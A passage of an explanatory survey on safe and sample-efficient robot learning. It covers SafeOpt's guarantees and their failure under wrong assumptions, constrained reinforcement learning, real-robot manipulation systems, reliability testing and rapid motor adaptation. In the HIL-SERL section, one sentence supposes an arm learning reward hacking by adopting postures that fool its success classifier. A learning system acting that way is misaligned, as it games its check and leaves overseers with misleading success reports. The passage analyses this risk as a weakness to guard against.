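Gain 3 has the highest upper bound, so a learner without a safety rule might try it next. SafeOpt can choose only between gains 1 and 2. It tests gain 2 next because that gain could be better than gain 1, its bounds are much further apart, and a good result would show that gain 3 is safe.

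Suppose it scores 14. From both flights, the model predicts 12.4 for gain 3, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The lower bound rises from −8.7 to 5.6, so gain 3 enters the safe set even though the drone has never flown with it. The lower bound for gain 4 is still −4.9, so the drone can't try that gain yet.

Much of this result comes from the designer's choice of length scale. With ℓ = 4, the model treats gain 3 as it treated gain 2 before, and the first flight is enough to allow both. With ℓ = 1, the first flight allows no new gain, so the search cannot leave gain 1. A stronger assumption of smoothness makes the learner more sample-efficient because each result lets it treat more untried settings as safe.

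The same belief determines whether the safety certificates are correct. If the designer assumes ℓ = 4, the calculated chance that gain 3 is unsafe is about 1.4% after the first flight. If the correct length scale is 2, the chance is 18%. The drone would fly with that gain whichever length scale is correct, and the designer would have no warning from the flight data so far.

### What the guarantee says

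Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the full version of SafeOpt tries satisfies every safety constraint. The designer chooses δ, which covers the whole run, however long it lasts. The researchers also prove that after a finite number of trials the algorithm finds settings within a chosen tolerance of the best it can safely reach. SafeOpt will not cross a band of unsafe settings to reach better ones that may lie beyond it.

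The theorem is a promise about the learning rule, and it depends on the following assumptions:

- The starting settings are truly safe.
- The measurement noise is of a well-behaved kind and the designer knows its scale R.
- The unknown function belongs to the family of functions that the kernel describes, and its norm is at most a known number B. The norm is roughly a measure of how large the function is and how sharply it varies, judged against the kernel.

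The caution factor β then has to be

β = B + 4R√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ is the most information that the trials so far could have given about the function. The factor grows with B because a function that can vary more sharply can hide a deeper drop between two tested points.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in the quadrotor experiments instead of using this formula, because the theoretical value can be too cautious in practice. They explain that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, rather than over the whole run. If the model's uncertainty is right, a setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of such settings would have about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting. The drone's real risk was probably lower, because most of the settings it tried were probably further from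 the limit, but nobody proved a figure for it. The 30 flights without a failure add little evidence of safety, because even 30 independent trials of a fixed controller without a failure would only support the claim that its failure rate is below about 10%.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also fixed the kernel before the first flight and did not refit it as data arrived. Refitting usually improves predictions, but the bounds may then fail to contain the true function. They acknowledge that the drone needs more flights when the designer assumes less in the prior.

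### When the assumed bound is wrong

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how well the guarantee holds in practice. As far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They tested the consequences in simulation, where they knew the true function and its norm.

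They generated a random function with a norm of 10, set a safety limit, and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. The table shows the number of runs in which SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting.

| How the experimenters set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Modern formula, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
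| Modern formula, with the true norm | 0 |

With the formula, about 100 runs, or 1%, were allowed to fail. More than 13 times that many failed when the norm was underestimated by a factor of four, and none failed when it was correct.

These rates show that the guarantee fails when its assumption is false, and that the constant used on the quadrotor can be far too small. With a norm of 10, the formula never gives a β below 10. The rates do not predict how often a real drone would crash. They come from one function whose safety limit was only slightly below its average, so much of the range was unsafe.

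Choosing a very large bound would also fail, because the drone would stay safe but learn nothing. In the example with one gain, β = 10 would put the lower bound for gain 2 at about −37. More flights at gain 1 would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the distance between the gains.

An engineer therefore needs an upper bound on the norm that is valid but still small enough to be useful. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Measurements can give a lower bound, but an upper bound requires knowledge of what happens between the measured points. The engineer also cannot tune the bound by trial and error first, because the tuning flights would have to be safe too.

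### Repairs and their own assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues propose two fixes. One, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β during the run from a modern, tighter formula. This makes the theorem apply again, but the engineer still has to know the norm.

Their other algorithm, LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety rule. It requires a limit L on how fast the score can change as the settings change, and a limit E on the measurement error. If a flight scores y, then a setting at distance d must have a true score of at least

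y − E − Ld

Suppose the first flight again scores 12, the measurement is off by at most 2, and the score can change by at most 4 points per unit of gain. Gain 3 then scores at least 12 − 2 − 8 = 2 and is safe. Gain 4 could score as low as −2, so it is not yet allowed. These lower bounds are certain if L and E are right. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which safe setting to try, but a bad model can only slow the search down. Engineers can therefore adjust β freely.

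LoSBO has not been proven to find the best reachable settings, although Fiedler and colleagues report that it outperformed the existing method on several classes of function in simulation. Its safety now depends on L. If the score can in fact change by 8 points per unit, a gain of 3 might score −6, and the drone would still fly with that setting.

Researchers disagree about which assumption is easier for an engineer to make. The original SafeOpt used a limit on the rate of change in addition to the norm. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed this limit for the quadrotor because they considered a kernel easier to specify. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the limit is easier to specify, because it has a plain physical meaning and control engineers have long worked with such limits. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the limit and the noise bound are also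 unknown, and that the limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It offers an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, with a proof of safety.

LoSBO's assumptions seem easier to examine. An engineer can estimate how much a drone's performance could change when a gain rises by a tenth, and that estimate can be shown to be wrong. Few engineers could do the same for a norm in a function space. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a later paper by the team behind Real-β-SafeOpt, argues that SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on a numerical bound on the norm cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice.

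### From two gains to a whole policy

SafeOpt suits problems with a few settings. A neural-network policy can have thousands of weights, which is too many to list every combination and calculate its bounds. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains such policies, usually handles safety through constrained reinforcement learning. The learner maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total of unsafe behaviour per episode, measured for example by speed above a limit or the force of collisions, below a number d. Because the constraint is on an average, a policy may satisfy it and still have some very bad episodes.

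Many algorithms of this kind are designed to meet the budget only at the end of training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to meet it in every training episode, a problem called safe exploration. Like PILCO, their algorithm models how the machine moves. It draws several complete versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process, each a different guess about how the machine responds. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within the budget, with a margin, in every version. As new data narrow the error bars, the algorithm trims the versions to fit, so more ambitious policies become acceptable.

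The policy must also visit situations about which the model is still uncertain, up to a set amount. When no safe policy can do this any more, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it has found.

They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes the same known bound B on the norm, now applied to the error in the initial model of the dynamics. It also assumes a starting policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the prior allows. The theorem therefore has the same difficulty that Fiedler and colleagues identified.

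It also needs enough sampled versions for at least one to lie close to the truth. The required number is at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of variables that describe the machine's state, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Take four variables, as for a cart and pole, a 5% chance of missing and an invented bound of B = 3. Even if φ were zero, the formula would ask for almost 200 million versions. Vignola and colleagues used 30.

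They used those 30 in simulations of a swinging pendulum and the cart-and-pole task. The algorithm stayed within its budget in every episode and reached near-optimal performance, while a version that trusted the model's average prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. The main experiments also sampled the dynamics in a simpler way than the theorem covers. The experiments are good evidence that checking many guesses is safer than checking one, but they do not test the theorem's figures.

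The researchers then moved to a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around a stack of tyres to a target. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, because Gaussian processes become too slow with so much data. The theorem does not cover this version. Before learning began, they recorded 25,000 steps (about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second) with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the networks on them. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

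The car drove better than the initial policy and kept the energy it lost in collisions within the set limit throughout, while the version that used only the average prediction lost more. The limit allowed light contact with the tyres, so "safe" here means that the car didn't hit them hard. Three runs are too few to say much about rare crashes.

### Does a faster learner fall less often?

Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) tried in *COP-Q* to make learning faster without making it less safe. They worked only in simulation and offer no guarantee about behaviour during training.

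The learner uses several networks called critics, each of which estimates the reward and safety that will follow from an action. These estimates tend to be too high, because the learner keeps choosing actions that the critics overestimate. A common remedy is to use an estimate below the critics' average. Lowering the reward and safety estimates separately can make them so low that the learner improves slowly, but adding them together and lowering the total can let a high reward estimate hide an overestimate of safety.

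COP-Q marks down safety first, using only the critics' disagreement about safety. It then marks down reward by an amount that takes account of how the two estimates vary together. With equal weights on the two, the reduction in reward is proportional to

s(r + √(1 − r²))

where s is the spread of the reward estimates and r is now their correlation with the safety estimates. If r is zero, the factor in brackets is 1. Li and colleagues measured an average correlation of −0.41 for a simulated humanoid, which makes the factor 0.50. The learner therefore marks down reward half as much, while its caution about safety is unchanged.

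They trained four simulated robots to move forward and ended an episode whenever the robot fell. They then ran each final policy for 1,000 test episodes and counted the falls. The table shows the average count, with the standard deviation in brackets. The hopper has one leg, the walker two and the ant four.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate for each objective, shared critics | 19 (14) | 88 (31) | 21 (12) | 970 (11) |
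| Separate critics for reward and safety | 16 (9) | 19 (10) | 22 (7) | 912 (83) |
| Lower estimate for the total | 253 (227) | 62 (19) | 31 (16) | 968 (25) |
| COP-Q | 7 (6) | 13 (6) | 23 (13) | 31 (22) |

Fast learning did not reliably produce safe policies. The method that marks down the total learned quickly on the hopper and the walker, but its hopper fell in about a quarter of the test episodes. COP-Q also learned quickly and had the fewest falls on three of the four robots. It made no clear difference on the ant, which is already stable.

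The humanoid results show a different connection between speed and safety. The three rival methods fell in more than 90% of episodes, so they had barely learned to keep the robot upright in the training given. COP-Q fell in about 3%, largely because it had learned the task. That is a large improvement, but a real humanoid that fell at that rate would still be dangerous to people nearby. The spread between training runs is also large compared with the average, so a buyer could not assume that a newly trained robot would match that average.

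These counts are for finished policies. The robots could fall any number of times while learning, which does no damage in a simulator. The results therefore provide little evidence about safe exploration.

In the falling test, Li and colleagues' safety signal included a bonus for forward speed as well as one for staying upright, partly because a plain record of upright or fallen produced too little disagreement between the critics. When they used the plain record instead, COP-Q lost its safety advantage over the method with separate critics, and its training became unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. Many real accidents provide only that kind of signal. A record that a drone has not crashed, for example, doesn't show how close it came to crashing.

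## Robot arms that learn on the real machine

A real robot arm can bend a connector or trap a hand on any attempt. Researchers still train arms on real hardware because simulators model contact poorly. For example, whether a memory card slides into its slot depends on friction, small position errors and how the card tilts in the gripper. Since 2024, several teams have cut the practice needed for such tasks to a few hours, and sometimes to minutes. In this section, a sample is one trial (one attempt at the task) unless stated otherwise.

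### How an arm learns to insert a memory card

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught robot arms 12 skills, including fitting a memory card into a motherboard, threading a timing belt over pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Their system, HIL-SERL, needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training for each skill except the timing belt, which took 6 hours.

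An operator first steers the arm with a 3D mouse and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train a classifier, a network that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The part of the policy that processes images was already trained on ordinary photographs, so it does not have to learn to process images from scratch.

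When the arm starts practising, it receives a reward of 1 if the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. A critic like those in COP-Q moves its estimate of future reward towards

r + γQ′

where r is the reward just received, Q′ is the critic's estimate for the next step and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.97, an action ten steps before success is worth 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. Credit for a success therefore spreads back through the trial, and quick successes score higher than slow ones. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

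An arm that moved at random would almost never insert the card, so the critic would be trained almost entirely on rewards of zero. To avoid this, HIL-SERL draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from a replay buffer of the robot's own trials.

The operator also watches the arm practise and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from. These corrections go into both stores. The operator steps in often at first and less as the arm improves. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that finish the task, because the critic then credits the robot's earlier actions with a success that the human produced.

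The trained arms reached 100% success on all 12 skills, while imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. In the longest test, three policies run in sequence assembled an IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation learning. Each policy could try its step twice. Ten trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 26%.

The learned success signal is a weak point. The classifier usually scores above 95% on test images, but the arm needs only one false success to earn a reward. If the classifier wrongly detects success in 1% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in a 50-image trial is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The arm could then learn reward hacking, by adopting postures that the classifier mistakes for success. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of the classifier's mistakes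 to correct it. Another remedy is to require several positive images in a row, although this helps less if the same misleading view causes them all.

### Starting from a general-purpose policy

Newer systems start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the company Physical Intelligence. The company pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then had it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

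After each batch of trials, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in 10 steps, so its actions had an advantage of +10. If the robot drops the cup and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 150 = −60. The researchers label each action positive or negative according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and train the model on all the data with the labels attached. In use, they give the model the positive label so that it produces the kind of action associated with progress, which lets it learn from failed trials without copying them.

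Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive, which assumes that experts always correct well. Yet they acknowledge that interventions disrupt the robot and vary in quality. A clumsy correction therefore enters the training data as an example of good behaviour.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and difficult laundry items per hour, and cut the failure rate by more than half. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs are evidence of endurance, but they don't establish a failure rate, because a robot can make a mistake, such as spilling a coffee, without ending the run.

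Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, freeze the large model and train a small network that adds a correction to each of its actions. They limit the size of the correction, so the arm explores actions close to those the model would choose. This method, PLD, started from 200 human-steered trajectories. Within two hours, the arm reached 100% success at picking up a cube and inserting a peg, without human corrections.

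The researchers then used the trained arm to produce better data for the large model. They let the original policy run for a random time, which often left the arm in an awkward position, before the corrected policy took over. After training on 200 of the resulting successful runs, the large model picked up the cube in all 30 trials. Models trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 10 trials, and those trained on data from a rival learning method succeeded in 16. These models often pushed the cube into a corner of the workspace, where the gripper jammed, a situation that neither of their datasets contained.

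In a harder task, two arms inserted and removed a graphics card. Each of the four stages needed up to eight hours of training. The arms then repeated the whole cycle for at least an hour without help. Attempts sometimes failed, but the system recovered.

### Ten minutes of practice with moving objects

Large models are slow, which matters when the target is moving. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) use a model that takes 67 milliseconds to choose its actions. On three of their four tasks, they added another 100 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or cheaper hardware. A ball rolling at half a metre per second moves about eight centimetres in those 167 milliseconds.

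While the arm carries out its current movements, the large model proposes 32 possible continuations. Just before the arm needs one, a small network uses the latest camera image to make a limited edit to each. A critic then picks the best of the 64 edited and unedited versions.

Before practice, the researchers trained the large model on demonstrations until it succeeded in at least roughly 30% of trials. They then allowed at most ten minutes of robot data per task. The task of taking an object from another arm needed under three minutes of data, at 30 steps a second. The table lists these results with the earlier ones.

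| Task | Practice on the robot | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Successful test trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf assembly, three policies (Luo and colleagues) | 4.75 hours in total | 20–30 per policy | Frequent at first, then fewer | 10 of 10 |
| Cube pick-up (Xiao and colleagues) | Up to 2 hours, then further data collection | 200 | None | 30 of 30 |
| Peg insertion (Xiao and colleagues) | Up to 2 hours, then further data collection | 200 | None | 30 of 30 |
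| Picking a block off a turntable (Dong and colleagues) | 10 minutes | Enough for about 30% success or more | None | 30 of 30 |
| Taking an object from a moving arm (Dong and colleagues) | 3 minutes | As above | None | 30 of 30 |
| Balancing a ball on a plate (Dong and colleagues) | 10 minutes | As above | None | 28 of 30 |
| Kicking a ball past a moving defender (Dong and colleagues) | 10 minutes | As above | None | 28 of 30 |

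Before practice, the model averaged 12.5 successes out of 30 on the four moving-object tasks. HIL-SERL's core learning algorithm, which here had demonstrations but no pretrained policy or human corrections, averaged 4.5 after the same ten minutes of practice. Most of the apparent speed-up since 2024 therefore seems to come from the pretrained policy.

By the 3/p rule, 30 successes out of 30 support the claim that the arm fails less than about 10% of the time. An arm that picked 1,000 blocks a day could still drop nearly 100 of them.

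Even that bound assumes that the testers would have accepted whatever result the 30 trials gave, but Dong and colleagues trained until a policy scored 30 out of 30 or the ten minutes ran out. An arm that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of a perfect score. If testers tried five successive versions with that failure rate, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 70%. A fresh set of trials after training had stopped would avoid this problem.

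### Why some training runs collapse

Practice can also make a robot worse. Yarden As, Dhruva Tirumala and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, using more than 100 training runs on physical machines. A Franka arm had to lift a cube, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled car had to park quickly. All three trained in simulation first.

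On the real machine, the critic's predictions are suddenly wrong. The policy shifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates, and these lead to situations where its predictions are even less reliable. The robot can lose skills it had before practice began.

The researchers analysed how critic errors reach the policy. Let e be the critic's error and suppose that each critic update multiplies it by a factor q, below 1. After M updates, the error distorts the next change to the policy by at most

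βCqᴹe

where β is the policy's step size and C describes how strongly critic errors affect the policy. A common default is to update both networks together, so M = 1. The recommended recipe uses M = 20. If q were 0.9, this would reduce qᴹ from 0.9 to 0.12. In simulated comparisons, the researchers also cut the policy's step size from 0.0003 to 0.00001. Together, these changes would make the bound about 220 times smaller.

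They found that three usual choices could harm learning on the real machines:

- When the policy and critic updated together at the same step size, none of the three robots improved.
- When the robot began learning with an empty replay store, performance dropped on the Go1 and the car. The arm learned well anyway.
- When a run used only its own data, it learned more slowly than runs that reused trials from earlier experiments.

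The remedies were to update the policy slowly and to fill the replay store before learning started, either with simulated data or with trials the robot made using its initial policy. In the runs with simulated data, half of each batch came from the simulator at first, and this share fell to zero as real trials accumulated. With the full method, the arm reached a near-perfect success rate in about ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials.

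The experiments also show the conflict between learning fast and learning stably, as the cleaning robot's step size did. Relying on real data earlier improved performance but made training less stable. Updating the critic more often for each real step makes better use of scarce samples but can amplify the critic's errors, which is why As and colleagues chose a fairly low update rate on hardware.

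They ran each experiment with three random seeds, which set chance factors such as the initial weights and the exploration noise. Their graphs show the mean and standard error. With three runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, so the spread of individual runs is typically about 1.7 times as wide as the error bars. Three successes in three runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

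The study is much stronger evidence about which settings work better than about reliability. Slow policy updates helped on three very different machines, but the 100 runs can't be treated as one large reliability test because the researchers deliberately changed the settings between them.

### Do fewer trials mean fewer accidents?

An arm that learns in 100 trials has fewer opportunities to break something than one that needs 500. This argument for sample efficiency works if the danger per trial and the supervision are the same in both cases. The expected number of damaging trials is

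N × h × (1 − g)

where N is the number of trials, h is the share that become hazardous, and g is the share of hazards that a person or safety device stops. Sample efficiency reduces N but does not necessarily reduce h, and a team that wants autonomous learning may also reduce g by removing the supervisor.

The following invented log keeps the quantities apart.

| | Slower learner with a supervisor | Faster learner without one |
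|---|---|---|
| Trials | 500 | 100 |
| Hazardous trials | 25 | 10 |
| Hazards stopped by a person | 22 | 0 |
| Hazards stopped by a force limit | 2 | 6 |
| Trials with damage | 1 | 4 |
| Resets by hand | 500 | 100 |

The faster learner gets into danger fewer times but does more damage. The supervisor prevents most of the harm the slower learner would otherwise do, so its lower damage count doesn't show that it is safer. Resets need a separate count because a person usually has to reach into the workspace to perform them. They also end the trial, so nobody sees what the robot would have done next.

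In HIL-SERL, much of the protection came from outside the learner. Luo and colleagues wanted a low-level controller that would be safe even when the policy tried random actions. For contact tasks, the controller makes the arm behave like a spring attached to a moving target position, and limits how far the target can move ahead of the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a gap of at most one centimetre, for example, the spring would push with no more than 10 newtons. The operator provided a second layer. The motherboard parts survived training, which is good evidence that the complete system protected them, but little evidence of what the policy would have done alone.

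As and colleagues likewise relied on people for resets and safety. Dong and colleagues trained their arms without human corrections, as did Xiao and colleagues, so these results are better evidence that a good prior can replace a supervisor. Both methods limit the size of each correction to the base policy's actions, but they don't limit where the arm ends up, because small corrections can accumulate. If full speed were 50 centimetres per second, a correction of 10% of full speed, sustained for two seconds, could shift the gripper by 10 centimetres unless the base policy compensated.

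*ReF-HIL* (2026) trains an arm on five tasks, using 20 demonstrations per task plus human corrections, and measures intervention alongside autonomous success and speed. Intervention counts are useful but hard to interpret, because an operator may step in to prevent a collision or merely to save time. A safety assessor would have to count these separately.

HIL-SERL's task reward is zero whether the arm misses the slot or cracks the card, so it may not distinguish a harmless failure from a damaging one. The reward also favours speed, and the trained arms finished 1.8 times as fast as arms trained to imitate people. Some of that gain may come from less hesitation, but if an arm followed the same path 1.8 times as fast, its kinetic energy would be about 3.2 times as high.

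Preventing incidents like the cube jamming the gripper can have a drawback, because Xiao and colleagues' arm became reliable partly by practising in awkward positions. A learner that avoids all such positions will have fewer accidents in training, but may not know how to recover when it gets into an awkward position in use. Some accidents will then happen in the workplace instead of the laboratory, where people expect them.

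### Physical time as a brake

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that physical experience takes time because an agent has to act and then wait for the consequences. An AI system may help design a drug quickly, but nobody can finish the trials overnight. Silver and Sutton suggest that this delay could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

For a robot that learns in rounds, the time required is roughly

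T = m(K/(rk) + L)

where m is the number of rounds, K the trials per round, r the trials that one robot can make in an hour, k the number of robots, and L the wait for results. Ten rounds of 300 one-minute trials take one robot 50 hours if results are immediate. A learner that needs a tenth of the trials per round takes 5 hours, and ten such robots take 30 minutes.

A learner that needs fewer trials is therefore slowed less by the time each one takes. Consequences that are slow to appear still limit how fast it can learn. If it takes a month to discover whether a joint has worked loose, ten successive rounds take at least ten months, however many robots take part. A learner that needs only three rounds could finish in three months, but no learner can get the first result in less than a month.

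Slow data collection holds back the first robot much more than later robots that start from a copy of its pretrained policy. Robots had to collect Amin and colleagues' tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in real time, but once training is finished, anyone with access to the weights can copy them and start from there.

A more sample-efficient learning rule shortens practice but does not reduce the number of test trials. By the 3/p rule, showing that an arm fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. At 20 seconds each, including the reset, these take 100 minutes, ten times as long as Dong and colleagues allowed for practice. Testing a general-purpose robot with 50 skills to the same standard for each skill would take 15,000 trials after every update, or 250 hours on one robot at a minute per trial. Sharing the trials among more robots would shorten that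 time.

The brake that Silver and Sutton describe slows every developer who needs physical experience, while a testing delay slows only those who choose to test or are required to. As learning becomes faster, control over the pace of deployment depends more on whether developers choose, or are required, to test.

### Collect, update, test and then deploy

A developer can separate learning from use. Robots first collect trials with a frozen policy. The developer then pools the data, trains a new version offline, tests it on old and new skills, and releases it only if it passes. Every robot then runs a fixed, tested version.

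Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied most of this cycle in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They collected trials on many tasks at once with a frozen policy, updated the system and repeated the process. They then tested it on the practised tasks and on tasks outside the training set. Methods that used a critic reliably prevented forgetting, while training only on successful trials did not. The critic methods also improved more on unfamiliar tasks as the variety of practice increased. These results make staged updates more attractive, because one round can improve many skills.

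One of the critic methods leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy proposes several actions and the critic selects one, so new experience changes the robot's behaviour only by updating the critic. An assessor who checks only that the policy's weights are unchanged would miss this update, so the version under test has to include the critic and anything else that affects the choice of action.

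The average success rate can also rise when a robot loses a skill entirely. Suppose a robot has 50 skills, each with a 90% success rate. If an update raises 49 of them to 93% and reduces the other to zero, the average rises to 91.1%. A release test therefore needs a minimum success rate for each important skill, and separate checks for force, collisions and other hazards that success rates don't measure.

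Amin and colleagues also collect data and then update offline. In each round, they retrain the original pretrained model on all the data collected for the task so far, which helps prevent drift. Each new version shares the previous version's starting point and includes its training data, but it is not a small modification of that version, so old test results are harder to apply to it.

The main alternative is to let each robot learn on the job, updating after every shift or even every trial. Such a robot could adapt at once when a café buys new cups, while one on a staged cycle would handle them poorly until the next release. But robots in different cafés would soon run different policies, and each policy would have too few trials to support a strong claim about its behavior. For machines that can injure people, the staged cycle seems the better default, with the option to stop the robot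 when conditions change too much.

Some on-the-job learning is easier to check. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), Kamil Dreczkowski and colleagues taught an arm 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each, using less than 24 hours of demonstrator time, or under 90 seconds per task. When the arm receives a request, it retrieves a suitable demonstration, lines up its gripper with the object and reproduces the recorded movement.

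Adding a new demonstration to the arm's memory doesn't change the old movements. But the arm can retrieve the new demonstration by mistake during an old task, for example by using the new movement for a jar when asked to open a bottle. A tester can check for this by running old requests through the retrieval step without moving the arm. The tester then needs to run physical trials of the new task and any old task that now retrieves a different demonstration.

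## Legged robots that adapt within a second

A walking robot that steps onto oil has a fraction of a second to change its gait before it falls, too little time to practise on the new surface as a robot arm practises a task. It can instead infer the conditions from its recent movement, as the cleaning robot did on a wet floor, while its weights stay fixed. In this section, a sample is one control step, in which the robot reads its sensors and sends one set of commands to its motors.

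Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, the best-known method of this kind, in *RMA* (2021) and tested it on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot made by Unitree. The robot walked without a camera, sensing only the angles and speeds of its 12 joints, the tilt of its body and whether each foot was touching the ground.

### Two stages of training in simulation

A policy trained in simulation often performs worse on the real robot because the simulator models contact poorly, the simulated body differs from the real one, and real ground varies more than simulated ground. Researchers call this the gap between simulation and reality. A common remedy is to randomise friction, load and other simulated conditions during training, so that the real conditions are likely to fall within the range covered.

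Rapid Motor Adaptation uses randomised simulation, and in the first stage it tells the policy what the conditions are. They consist of 17 numbers, which describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses these numbers, e, into eight numbers, z. The policy π then chooses an action a from the robot's current state x, its previous action a′ and z:

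z = μ(e) and a = π(x, a′, z)

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together on 1.2 billion simulated samples. At 100 samples a second, a real robot would need about 139 days of walking to collect them, but the simulation took about a day on a desktop computer.

The real robot cannot measure e, so in the second stage another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is possible because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the conditions. For example, a heavily loaded leg lags behind its target. The simulator provides the correct z at every moment, so the module can learn from labeled examples.

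Kumar and colleagues collected those examples by letting the simulated robot walk with the module's own estimates of z, which were poor at first, and trained the module to give the correct z for whatever movement followed. If the examples had come only from a robot that walked with the correct z, the module would have been trained only on good walking and might have failed as soon as the robot stumbled.

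The module doesn't estimate the 17 original numbers, because the policy can respond without them. Different conditions can affect movement in the same way. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors may both make a leg lag.

### Half a second on an oily sheet

In one test, the researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. The robot adapted in the following steps:

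1. On the dry part, the policy sends target joint angles 100 times a second, using the latest estimate of z. The module updates the estimate about ten times a second.
2. About two seconds into the recorded run, the robot starts to slip and its regular gait breaks up.
3. The slips enter the half-second history, and the module's estimate changes. Two of the eight numbers shift visibly.
4. The policy receives the new estimate and now responds to the same joint readings with different commands. The knee torque settles at a slightly higher level, and the rhythm of the steps roughly recovers.
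5. The estimate keeps its new values while the surface stays slippery.

The robot crossed the oily sheet in 90% of runs, adapting without any change to its weights. Once it has walked on a dry floor for more than half a second, the slips have dropped out of its history, and it has no stored record of the oil. If it meets the same sheet a minute later, it has to slip again before it can adapt.

### Trials on the real robot

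In indoor tests, Kumar and colleagues compared the method with the manufacturer's controller and with the same policy with the adaptation module turned off. They ran five trials per task, but only two when a method failed so badly that more trials might have damaged the robot.

With the module on, the robot crossed a mattress and uneven foam in every trial and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. It carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot failed on the uneven foam and began to sag with an 8 kg load. With the module off, it rarely fell under heavier loads but didn't move forward.

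Outdoors, the adaptive robot walked over sand and mud and through tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% on the steps of a hiking trail. The robot cannot see, so it had no warning of the sudden drops on the steps that preceded some failures, or of the rocks that blocked several legs at once in others.

These trials show that the method works on real ground, but they are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. Five successes in five trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

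### Adaptive policies and robust policies

The main alternative is a robust policy, which trains in the same randomised simulation but neither receives nor estimates the conditions. It therefore has to learn one way of walking that is acceptable in all of them. It performs somewhat worse than an adaptive policy, but it makes no estimate of the floor that could be wrong.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. They trained three policies separately with each method and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second.

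| Policy | Information about the conditions | Successful episodes | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Correct z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Estimate of z | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Robust | None | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Direct estimation | Estimate of the original conditions | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, module off | No estimate from movement | 52.1% | 1.15 m |

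Adaptation closed about 80% of the gap in success rate between the robust policy and the expert. Even the expert failed in 23.8% of episodes, so perfect inference would remove only about a tenth of the adaptive robot's failures. Preventing the rest would require a better way of walking or a camera.

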